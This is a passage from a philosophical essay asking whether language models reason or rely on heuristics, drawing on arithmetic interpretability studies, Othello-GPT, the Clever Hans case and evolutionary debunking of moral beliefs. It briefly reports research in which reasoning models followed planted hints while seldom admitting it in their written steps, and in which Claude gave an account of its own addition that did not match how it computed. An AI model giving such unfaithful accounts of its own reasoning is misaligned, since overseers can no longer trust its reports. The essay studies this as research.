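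Zhou and colleagues described these effects as waves along the number line, which they call Fourier features. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has the same height at 8, 18 and 108, so it can encode the final digit. A wave that repeats every 520 numbers rises and falls slowly, so it can encode the rough size. If this slow wave peaks at 108, its height at 107 is still 99.99% of the maximum, so it barely distinguishes the two numbers. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers does so easily, because it is at its highest at 108 and its lowest at 107. The slow waves therefore narrow the answer to a range, and the fast ones pick out a number within it.

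The researchers tested this by filtering out either the slow or the fast waves and measuring the model's accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention heads | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors were also of the expected types. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the final digit right. Without fast waves in the attention heads, it missed by less than 6. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of the mechanism, because many other kinds of features and rules also help to produce answers across the four arithmetic operations. The filtering experiments covered only a model specially trained on addition, but Zhou and colleagues found the waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without such training, once they put a few worked examples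 in the prompt. They could not look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all the addition errors they saw from those models were multiples of 10, as one would expect if separate processes produced the final digit and the rough size.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a specific algorithm for how models add. The paper studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, the internal representations of the numbers lie close to a helix, a curve that combines circles with a straight line. Nine values give the position of a number *a* on the helix: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock that completes a turn every T numbers.

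On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. On the circle for T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, or one full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 4, the final digit of 14. The circles for T = 2 and T = 5 give other remainders, and the circle for T = 100 and the straight line give the size of the sum. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers' helices to the final position, MLPs in layers 14–18 produce the helix of the sum, and MLPs in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer.

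Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether the model depends on the helix. Replacing the network's real representation of a number with the nine-value approximation restored most of the support for the right answer. Removing just the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole representation. They concluded that models trained on general text learn to implement complex mathematical algorithms.

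Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step in the model, the calculation that turns a hand by the right amount. A network could do this with identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. They allow that the clock may be one method among several, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix of the sum had a weaker effect. The helix also fitted other tasks less well. For integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, a general-purpose statistical summary of the representation supported the answer better.

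Later studies have found similar arrangements. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses interventions to provide evidence that different groups of neurons produce the different digits of a result in parallel, across many models and ways of dividing numbers into tokens. It describes this as a structured process and "not merely" heuristics. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced computations in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The news article *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work* describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of steps estimates the total at about 92, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. The result is 95, but when asked about its method, Claude describes carrying the 1.

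*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 study by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that such a mechanism can be used for more than sums. It describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by working out several remainders at once. The model uses the same neurons to find the month six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The neurons fall into groups according to the remainder they handle, and a single neuron's activity looks very similar across tasks. When the researchers changed the neurons' output, the model named a different month. But they had to increase the signals to many times their natural size, so the experiment shows that the neurons can determine the answer but is weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute to it.

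Although these teams used different methods, most found that the model works out the rough size of a total separately from its remainders or final digits. Size and remainders both bear on why an answer is correct, and together they determine the answer. The arithmetic studies therefore support only the half of the mechanism premise that concerns heuristics, and do not show models relying on shortcuts.

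### A network that plays Othello

Researchers have found more local rules in Othello-GPT, a small network trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal in the board game Othello. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by placing a disc at one end when they already have a disc at the other end. The network receives only a list of moves, not the board. Yet researchers can read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers, and when they edit those numbers, the network predicts moves that are legal on the altered board.

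In 2024, researchers investigated how the network works out the state of the board. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. This rule applies only to those squares, and it is sometimes wrong because the neuron becomes active even if one of the discs in between belongs to the wrong player. Later layers correct the error. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and for about 75% of them the researchers found a neuron in one of three middle layers that detects them almost perfectly. Switching off these neurons slightly lowered the probability of the corresponding moves and hardly affected others.

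The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a short general algorithm operating alongside them. Othello-GPT predicts illegal moves in only about 0.01% of cases, so a large enough collection of local rules can come very close to perfect performance. Nikankin and colleagues point out that this is less surprising for a board game than for arithmetic, where no rule of this type is likely to cover all possible results.

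Othello-GPT's design may also explain why it has no recognisable procedure. A person following a game can update a mental board after every move, but Othello-GPT completes its representation of the board only in its later layers, and its early layers cannot use that representation when they process the next move. It has to reconstruct the current position from the list of moves in a few steps, and many local rules working in parallel may be close to the best way of doing that.

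### One circuit under two descriptions

Patching and ablation show which components cause an answer. Setting certain neurons to zero makes Llama3-8B get some sums wrong, and filtering out low-frequency components of GPT-2-XL's activations makes it give answers that are off by tens or hundreds. These results hold whether the mechanism is called a heuristic or an algorithm. That label is an interpretation, and so is the claim that the mechanism's parts are independent. Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules that combine to give an answer as unrelated. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) restates their account, but describes the same neurons as specialists that "cooperate" to produce the prediction.

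Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and so did Kantamneni and Tegmark, but one team concluded that such models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic while the other found an algorithm for addition. For addition, both descriptions could be largely right. Consider this procedure for *a* + *b*:

1. Find the remainders that the total leaves when divided by 2 and by 5.
2. Estimate the total.
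3. Give the number nearest the estimate that has those remainders.

The two remainders determine the final digit, so this method is similar to the digit and rounding rules for 48 + 33, and it always works if the estimate is close enough. It is short and general, and it counts as an algorithm by any ordinary standard. A network could carry it out with thousands of neurons that each do a fraction of one step. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active when either number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Such neurons look like a collection of separate rules when listed one at a time, but they look like parts of a method when grouped by what they contribute.

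Nikankin and colleagues' ablations don't show which of these descriptions is right, because removing the neurons for even numbers should mainly damage sums with even numbers whether those neurons are an isolated rule or part of a step in a larger procedure. Imperfect accuracy doesn't settle the question either. People who use the school method sometimes forget to carry, but they are still using a method. A network that follows the three steps with a poor estimate would also make errors, mostly multiples of 10, as Zhou and colleagues observed.

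*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not expect a network to have one true division into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. The paper proposes judging a description by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the system does. The list of rules may be best for predicting which sums will fail when particular neurons stop working, while working out whether the model can also add months requires the description of the shared method.

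Several descriptions can be acceptable without being equally good, and one way to compare them is by how much a short description explains. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a single formula based on their helix, they kept about 75% of the performance. This substantially supports a common structure but leaves a quarter of the performance unexplained. The 91% match between neurons and rules in Llama3-8B is higher but was easier to achieve, because a neuron needed only about 60% overlap with one of hundreds of candidate rules, including 83 remainder rules for each number and another 83 for the result.

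The other test is whether the mechanism carries over to new tasks, as Goodfire's addition module does with months and days. We would not expect rules fitted separately to written sums to carry over in this way. By both tests, the case for an algorithm is fairly good for addition and much weaker for division, where the helix fits less well and some neurons promote sets of results with no apparent connection.

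The same model can therefore have a compact method for one operation and a looser collection of rules for another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* generalises this point. It treats the discovery of a compact circuit that connects many facts as a mark of understanding principles, and notes that heuristics continue to operate alongside such circuits. It therefore matters which mechanism the model uses for a given task. Some small networks switch mechanisms during training. They seem only to memorise examples for a long period, then abruptly begin to solve new ones, and their internal complexity usually falls.

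The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* suggests that it may be useful to treat all computation in neural networks as heuristics, which it defines as simple, local functions learned from the training data. On this view, a network can handle new cases by combining its heuristics in ways that did not occur in training, and even planning could consist of many such functions working together. Othello-GPT is one of the essay's examples. The essay warns that some versions of its thesis are unfalsifiable, because with a large enough bag anything can count as a combination of heuristics. It also warns that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so the published evidence will tend to favour rules.

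That definition is so broad that it is hard to use in a debunking argument. It includes any lookup and any arithmetic or logical operation, so it also covers the school method of addition, in which pupils memorise the sums of single digits and learn a rule for carrying. If that method is a bag of heuristics, the mechanism premise is true of the pupil as well as the model, and it gives no reason to treat them differently. The premise is more specific if "heuristics" means separate rules with no common method behind them. In that sense, the evidence supports it well for division in a few open models, but the evidence on addition partly counts against it, and none of these experiments traced how a model produces a long proof.

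## Clever Hans and the test that removed the cue

People who suspect that a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons often compare it with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. In the autumn of 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered how Hans got his answers, and the scientific case that the horse could count collapsed. This debunking argument worked, so its steps are a guide to what the argument from heuristics would need to succeed.

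### What the horse appeared to do

Hans was a horse whose owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and food rewards. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. According to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911; German original 1907), he added 2/5 and 1/2, tapping 9 and then 10, named the factors of 28, told the time, spelled German words using a numbered table of letters, and gave the day of the week for any date. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. A simple trick seemed unlikely, because von Osten charged no admission and Hans also answered other people when his master was away.

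In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, watched Hans for hidden signals and found none. They ruled out tricks and familiar kinds of unintentional signs. They took no position on whether Hans could think, though many people believed they had.

Two authors credited Hans with an enormous mechanical memory, and one of them called him a "four-legged computing machine". Others suspected secret signals, smells or rays from the questioner's brain. Any of these might have explained a good public performance, so another exhibition could not distinguish between them.

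### Trials in which nobody knew the answer

Pfungst worked with Carl Stumpf, who directed the Psychological Institute in Berlin, and Erich von Hornbostel, who kept the records. He first got the horse used to him, until it answered him as readily as it answered von Osten. Then he compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did.

In one experiment, Hans saw a card whose number was hidden from everyone else, and the questioner asked him to tap the number. The questioner then looked at the card and asked again. When von Osten was the questioner and the card showed 8, Hans tapped 14 before von Osten had seen it and 8 afterward. When the card showed 10, he tapped 17 and then 10. In the addition trials, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total.

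| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody present knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a given word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial to test other explanations for Hans's failures. Von Osten and his supporters blamed tiredness or stubbornness, or held that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. If Hans had been tired, he should have failed on both kinds of trial. The last explanation would require him to lose and regain respect for the questioner with every card.

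Keeping the answer from everyone present was difficult. When Pfungst asked Hans for the weekdays of 14 dates, the horse got 4 right. The groom was standing by, and he turned out to know the weekdays of exactly those four dates, which were close to the day of the experiment. Hans failed on the more remote dates.

Next, Pfungst tested which sense Hans relied on. He fitted blinders 15 centimetres square and had the questioner stand beside the horse, sometimes in view and sometimes not. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 2 of the 35 in which he could not. In another 11 trials, it was uncertain whether he had seen the questioner. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had given a less clear result because Hans strained to see past them. He was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he definitely did not see the questioner and in 72% of the 39 doubtful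 ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind ones, which raised Hans's success rate without sight of the questioner to about 53% and made sight seem not to matter much. A control that only partly removes a cue can therefore make an ability look real.

### The movement and its imitation

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and torso slightly forward to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners, including Pfungst himself, made the same movements without knowing it. If Pfungst concentrated hard enough on a number, his head jerked whether he wanted it to or not.

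To check that Hans stopped because the questioner moved, and not the other way round, one observer timed the questioner's head and another timed the horse's foot. With Pfungst as questioner, the head moved before the foot in 92–100% of trials. With von Osten, whose movements were much smaller, the results were poor, and in one series the order was reversed every time. Pfungst attributed this to the observers' lack of practice, and their later series did mostly show the head moving first. The timing evidence alone would still have left some room for doubt.

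Pfungst could control Hans's answers by deliberately imitating questioners' head movements. Lowering his head was enough to start Hans tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the horse had reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. He could also get both "yes" and "no" in answer to the same question by moving his head. When he and Stumpf stood side by side, each thinking of a different number, Hans tapped Pfungst's number in all ten trials.

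The signal explained mistakes that made no sense as mistakes in arithmetic. Von Osten once asked how much the numerator of 7/8 must increase to make a whole number, and Hans repeatedly tapped too many times. With 5/8 he was right immediately. The two questions are about equally hard, but the first answer is 1, which was among the hardest responses to get from Hans, whoever was asking, and the second is 3, which was among the easiest. When von Osten sent him to fetch a cloth of a particular colour, 73% of the errors were cloths lying right next to the correct one. Hans was following the direction his master faced, so his errors depended on the cloths' positions, not their colours.

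### Why this debunking succeeded

Four facts about the cue carried the argument:

1. It was not part of the problem. The sum of 3 and 4 is the same whether or not anyone leans forward, so Pfungst could take the movement away and leave the sum as it was.
2. It carried someone else's answer. The questioner had already done the arithmetic, which is why a single cue could account for success with fractions, calendars and spelling.
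3. Without it, the success disappeared. Hans was right 90–100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% of the time when nobody did.
4. A false cue produced a false answer, even when the sum was easy.

The head movements alone would have been an undercutting defeater, leaving open whether Hans could add, because a horse that could add might also have learned to watch its master. His failures when the cue was removed were a rebutting defeater, because he got only 3 of 31 sums right and a horse that could add should have got far more. With both kinds of evidence, Pfungst could write that Hans could not read, count or calculate.

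Pfungst and Stumpf disagreed about what Hans's failure showed about other animals. Stumpf thought that if four years of patient teaching had brought out no trace of conceptual thinking, this supported the philosophers who denied it to animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals. Pfungst was more careful, because Hans lived alone in a courtyard and domestication might have dulled the minds of horses. He also thought that nobody had yet proposed a suitable way to find out whether animals have conceptual thought, so one horse's failure could not rule it out. Stumpf's inference relied on a kind of scope premise that extends a finding about one animal to a large part of the animal kingdom.

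### Rico, a dog that passed

A century later, a border collie named Rico faced the same suspicion. His owners reported that he knew the names of more than 200 objects. Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer tested him in 2004, randomly dividing 200 of his objects into 20 sets of 10. An experimenter laid out one set in a room while Rico and his owner waited next door. The experimenter then joined them and told the owner which two objects to ask for, one after the other. Rico went into the other room alone, so nobody's posture could guide him there.

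Rico, a dog, brought the right object 37 times out of 40. Choosing at random, he would have got about four right. The researchers also put a new object among seven familiar ones and asked for it by a word Rico had never heard, and he could pick it out.

The controls showed that the words were guiding Rico's choices, but not what he understood by them. Fischer thought Rico used simple logic to infer that the new word must belong to the new toy, because the familiar toys already had names. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that children learn words in many ways, whereas Rico learned them only by fetching things for a reward. Ruling out the Clever Hans explanation therefore left open whether Rico's ability deserves a name like "understanding". An arithmetic circuit raises a similar issue, since its answers depend on the question and the dispute is about what kind of process connects them.

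### Cues in machine learning

Researchers in AI use "Clever Hans effect" for a system that does well on a test by relying on a shortcut. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, express this in terms of probabilities. Let *x* be the whole input, *y* the correct answer and *z* some feature of the input that has no causal bearing on the answer. If, in the training data,

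P(*y* | *z*) ≈ P(*y* | *x*),

then a model that uses only *z* will make about as few errors there as a model that uses everything. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training data and preserve the same link, so the model scores well on them too. It fails when it meets data in which the link no longer holds. Among the review's examples are programs that classify chest X-rays partly by signs of which hospital or scanner produced the image, and programs that judge skin lesions partly by whether there is a ruler in the photograph.

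The best-known case again involves horses. In 2019, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. They computed which parts of each picture most influenced its decision. For some pictures, it was a corner with a tag naming the photograph's source, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer identified a horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier identified one. Both of Pfungst's interventions worked here, but the tag explains only part of the classifier's success. The classifier must have used something else for the four fifths of horse pictures that had no tag.

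In the same year, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which introduced HANS, a test of entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, when the second sentence follows from the first, the two tend to share most of their words. HANS includes pairs that share their words even though the second sentence doesn't follow. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The four models tested did well on the ordinary test, but on these pairs they scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. That is more informative than chance performance, for the same reason that 14 taps for 3 + 4 are. A system that didn't know the answer would be right about half the time, so being wrong almost every time suggests that it is following a misleading rule. The models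 improved a great deal when the researchers added examples like these to the training data, so much of the problem was in the data. These systems were small by present standards, and their scores are weak evidence about current models.

Multiple-choice tests contain a cue in the order of the options. Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2024), in *HANS, are you clever?*, rearranged the options in four benchmarks and found that performance dropped significantly and that models tended to choose the first option. They suggest that the models rely on structural heuristics and that this puts their reasoning abilities in question. How much doubt this casts depends on how well the models still do without the cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can work out 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks the first option for the rest. It scores 100% if the right option always comes first, 70% if right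 answers are spread evenly (60 plus a quarter of 40), and 60% if the right option never comes first. Even in the worst case the model keeps the 60% it worked out, whereas Hans got almost nothing right once Pfungst removed his cue.

Ranaldi and Zanzotto also found that asking the models to write out their steps reduced the effect, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the models had only a positional rule. People show comparable weaknesses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", though the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example, among others, to argue that a predictable lapse in one kind of task does not necessarily mean that the underlying capacity is missing. They would still lower their confidence in a capacity after a failure, unless an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model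 having it.

A newer experiment is closer to the Hans case because the cue carries somebody's answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. The models often switched to the hinted answer, including when it was wrong. When they did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written steps only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. So the written steps were a poor guide to whether the model had used the cue, just as von Osten's sincere account of his teaching was a poor guide to how Hans answered. Here too, unlike Hans, the models could answer many questions without a hint.

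### Morgan's Canon

Psychologists who study animals have a rule for cases like Hans, known as Morgan's Canon. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Stumpf held a similar view before the investigation. He would accept that Hans had conceptual thought once a careful examination showed that nothing else explained the facts.

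Pfungst didn't need Morgan's canon. His two hypotheses predicted different results when nobody knew the answer, and the results fit only one of them. The canon seems to imply that we shouldn't credit a language model with reasoning if heuristics explain its correct answers. But it only matters when the evidence fits both explanations, and then it's fair to ask why we should prefer the lower one.

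The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that we can be wrong about an animal either by crediting it with a capacity it lacks or by denying it a capacity it has. A rule that always favours the lower faculty protects against only the first error. He also argues that evolutionary considerations can favour the higher faculty. If humans and chimpanzees behave alike, and humans do so because of a certain mental process, it may take fewer evolutionary changes for both to have inherited that process than for each species to have arrived at the behaviour in its own way. No comparable argument is available for language models, because they share no ancestor with us.

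In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), Simon Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with a rule he calls evidentialism, under which nobody should endorse an explanation unless the evidence favors it over the alternatives. The rule applies equally to higher and lower explanations, so when the evidence favors neither, we should suspend judgement. It would still have ruled out believing that Hans did arithmetic, because Pfungst's trials favored the lower explanation. If a model's answers fit both inference and heuristics, evidentialism supports only suspending judgement about whether the model reasons, whereas Morgan's Canon would have us explain the answers without reasoning.

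Morgan allowed an exception to his canon when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. The canon also needs a scale from lower to higher, and it isn't clear where the mechanisms found in language models belong on one. For addition, a list of rules about digits and ranges and a method that adds angles on a circle may be two descriptions of the same circuit. If so, the canon gives no reason to prefer the list, even though it seems the lower of the two.

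### From the horse to the arithmetic circuit

The sums that Nikankin and colleagues studied in Llama3-8B look different from the horse's sums at almost every step:

| | Hans | Entailment models tested on HANS | Llama3-8B on two-number sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the answer depends on | The questioner's head | Words that the two sentences share | Size, remainders and digits of the numbers |
| Does it bear on why the answer is right? | No | Very little | Yes |
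| Who worked out the answer? | The questioner | Nobody | The network |
| What happens when the feature is absent or misleading but the problem is intact? | Success falls to 10% or less | Success falls far below chance | The test cannot be run, because other digits make another sum |

The last row matters most. The feature behind a shortcut can stop matching the right answer outside the training data, but the final digit and approximate size of a total always determine the answer together. The network might still estimate the size badly for numbers unlike those it learned from and get the answer wrong. That would be a calculation error, and it would not show that the rules had been following something irrelevant.

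Pfungst's blinders removed Hans's cue but left him able to hear the question and do the sum, if he could do sums. Ablation leaves the question in place and damages the part of the network that answers it. Switching off a few dozen neurons per layer brought the accuracy of one of the smaller models close to zero, much as blinders did with Hans. But a person with an injury to the brain areas that handle numbers may also lose the ability to subtract, and nobody infers that the person never subtracted. The same objection applies to activation patching. It can push a model towards the answer to a different sum, as a false head movement pushed Hans to 14, but it does so by transplanting the network's own processing of that other sum.

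A fairer counterpart to Pfungst's test would keep the sum and change everything else, including the wording, the examples in the prompt and any hint of the answer. De Leeuw and colleagues did something similar with their disguised sums, which two of their four models always recognised.

The comparison with Hans therefore fits some findings about language models much better than others. It fits the circuits that Chan and colleagues described, which rely on whether a name is repeated, because changing one sentence makes the model draw an invalid conclusion as predictably as Pfungst could make Hans tap 14 times. However, that cue comes from the text itself, whereas the jerk of a head gave Hans someone else's answer. The comparison also fits models that follow a planted hint. It does not fit the arithmetic circuit, and it helps little with OpenAI's geometry proof. Nobody knew that answer beforehand,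 just as nobody knew the answer to the sum that von Osten and Pfungst whispered to Hans, but the model got its problem right.

Ruling out such a cue doesn't show that the model reasoned, since it may still have relied entirely on heuristics inside the network. But the debunker then has to say what calculation is. Pfungst never had to, because a horse that stops tapping when a man's head moves isn't calculating on anyone's definition. Someone who denies that a network is calculating when it finds a total from the total's approximate size and remainders must defend a definition against people who would call that adding.

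## Evolutionary debunking of moral beliefs

Pfungst could remove the cue and watch Hans fail, but philosophers who try to debunk moral beliefs by their origins can't rerun human history without natural selection to see which beliefs about right and wrong remain. They argue instead that if natural selection and upbringing can explain why people believe that cruelty is wrong, without assuming that it *is* wrong, then the fact that people believe it seems to be poor evidence that it is true. The usual target is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. After decades of dispute, it is fairly clear what such an argument has to assume.

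### The burning cat and the proton

Gilbert Harman gave an early version of this argument in *Ethics and observation* (1977). Someone sees hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and sees that this is wrong. Harman compares this person with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks "There goes a proton". Both judge immediately, using concepts they already had, so ethics and physics are alike in this respect.

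The two cases differ in what explains the observer's thought. The physicist's thought is evidence of a proton only because the best explanation of it is that a proton caused the trail the physicist saw. If the physicist's training and expectations alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not support the theory. To explain the other observer's thought, we have to assume that a cat is burning and that the observer has certain moral principles. Adding that burning the cat really is wrong doesn't seem to improve the explanation. Numbers don't cause thoughts either, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly. Harman finds no similar role for morality in explaining observations.

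Some would conclude that there are no moral facts, a view called nihilism. Harman takes nihilism seriously but questions the inference, which assumes that we can have evidence only for claims that help explain what we observe. Claims about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, but we can still have evidence for them. He also describes a moderate nihilism on which moral judgements express feelings or give commands. On that view, moral judgements can explain nothing without being defective, just as "Alas!" can.

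Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that the wrongness of an act does affect what people think of it. If setting fire to the cat had not been wrong, the act would have had to differ in some other way, such as causing no suffering, and the observer would not have condemned it. A follower of Harman can answer that the suffering alone explains the condemnation. Sturgeon's reply also assumes that suffering makes the act wrong, and a debunker will ask what justifies this assumption. Most later replies to debunking arguments face the same question.

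### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) adds an evolutionary history to Harman's point. Joyce argues that our ancestors evolved a moral sense, and that the best explanation of how this happened does not assume that anything was right or wrong. Moral judgements helped people cooperate, and would have done so whether or not they were true.

Joyce illustrates the worry with a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and another that makes them believe he won. McBrayer (2018) quotes the passage in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*. Someone who has always believed that Napoleon lost finds out that somebody once slipped them the first pill. Joyce thinks this should undermine their confidence. The belief is true, and the discovery is no reason to think it false. But the discovery undermines their grounds for believing it, since the other pill would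 have made them just as sure of the opposite. In Pollock's terms, the discovery is an undercutting defeater.

The fact that moral beliefs helped our ancestors to reproduce doesn't show that we would have them whether or not they were true. Natural selection may also have disposed people to believe that one and one make two, but that belief helped them because it is true. An ancestor who saw two lions enter a cave and one leave did well to stay outside only because there was still a lion in there. Joyce's argument therefore depends on a difference between moral beliefs and simple arithmetic. We can explain why moral beliefs were useful without assuming that they are true, which we can't do for arithmetic.

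Joyce concludes that nobody has grounds to believe or disbelieve moral claims. He doesn't recommend giving up moral talk, which people might keep as a useful fiction.

### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street gave the argument its best-known form in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her argument covers value judgements in general, including any judgement that something is good or that someone has a reason to do it.

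Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on these judgements. People in very different cultures agree that the survival of their children matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who have treated them well. The opposite judgements are logically possible, but a creature that felt obliged to harm its benefactors and neglect its young would have left few descendants, and hardly anyone thinks that way. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that help they have received calls for help in return. Street thinks that natural selection acted on such unreflective tendencies long before anyone could put them into words, and that these tendencies later shaped people's considered judgements. If we had evolved to live like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our ethics would probably be different.

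A realist then has to either assert or deny that natural selection is related to the independent truths about value.

If the realist denies that natural selection is related to the truths about value, then selection has pushed our judgements in directions that have nothing to do with those truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, because there are far more wrong places to land. Most of our judgements about value would then probably be false, which Street considers far-fetched.

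The realist may object that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But people reflect by assessing some value judgements in light of others, and on this horn of the dilemma natural selection has distorted them all, so reflection doesn't remove the distortion.

Suppose instead that the realist says evolution's influence on our values is related to the truths about value. Since the realist holds that these truths are independent of what anyone values, Street argues that the relation can only be tracking, meaning that our ancestors survived and reproduced better because they could recognise truths about value, just as they did because they could recognise predators. This is a scientific hypothesis, so it has to be compared with other explanations. Street's alternative is the "adaptive link account", on which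 a judgement about value works rather like a reflex. A reflex links touching a hot surface to withdrawing the hand. The judgement that one should return favours links receiving help to giving it, which benefits creatures that live together whether or not the judgement is true.

She gives three reasons to prefer the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it requires no independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is obscure why noticing such truths would help anyone to survive. A creature that fails to notice a predator can be eaten, but nobody can physically run into a truth about value. Finally, it explains more. Many people have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and on reflection many of us think the tendency mistaken. The adaptive link account explains this tendency easily, but a realist can hardly say that people have it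 because it is correct. Nor can a realist explain why nobody believes that purple objects are a reason to scream just by saying that the belief is false.

A realist might try to escape this dilemma by treating our grasp of value as a by-product of some other ability, much as astrophysics is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. Street replies that the dilemma then applies to that other ability. If it had nothing to do with truths about value, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that it produced a specialised capacity to detect them, just as it would be if the human eye had emerged by accident from selection for something else.

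Street concludes that realism is false because it implies that our judgements are mostly false. If what is valuable ultimately depends on what valuing creatures would endorse after reflection, then natural selection helped to supply the starting points for that reflection, and a match between our judgements and what is valuable would not be a coincidence.

### The general form

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, extracts a pattern that these arguments share with many others:

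- Causal premise: some process explains why a person holds a belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process is off-track, which means that it would produce the same belief whether or not the belief were true.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

The simplest off-track process is tossing a coin to decide what to believe. Wishful thinking is another off-track process, as when a mother would admire her son whatever he did.

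Showing that a belief has some cause unrelated to its truth is not enough to satisfy the causal premise, because every belief has such causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this does not discredit relativity. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease first gave Marx the idea, he may have gone on to find good reasons for it. The off-track process has to explain the belief so completely that it leaves no role for a truth-tracking process. If a belief rests on reasons, the debunker has to address those too, so debunking is most effective against beliefs that people can support only by appealing to intuition.

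Harman's argument doesn't quite fit the pattern. Alexander Prescott-Couch separates "explanatory" arguments, that a kind of thing probably doesn't exist because it isn't needed to explain why people believe in it, from "off-track" arguments, that people's belief in it is unjustified. Harman's argument is explanatory, and Joyce's is off-track. Someone could make either kind of argument about language models. An explanatory argument could be that heuristics explain everything that reasoning was supposed to explain, and an off-track argument could be that people would have believed the model reasons whether or not it did.

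### Replies that question the history

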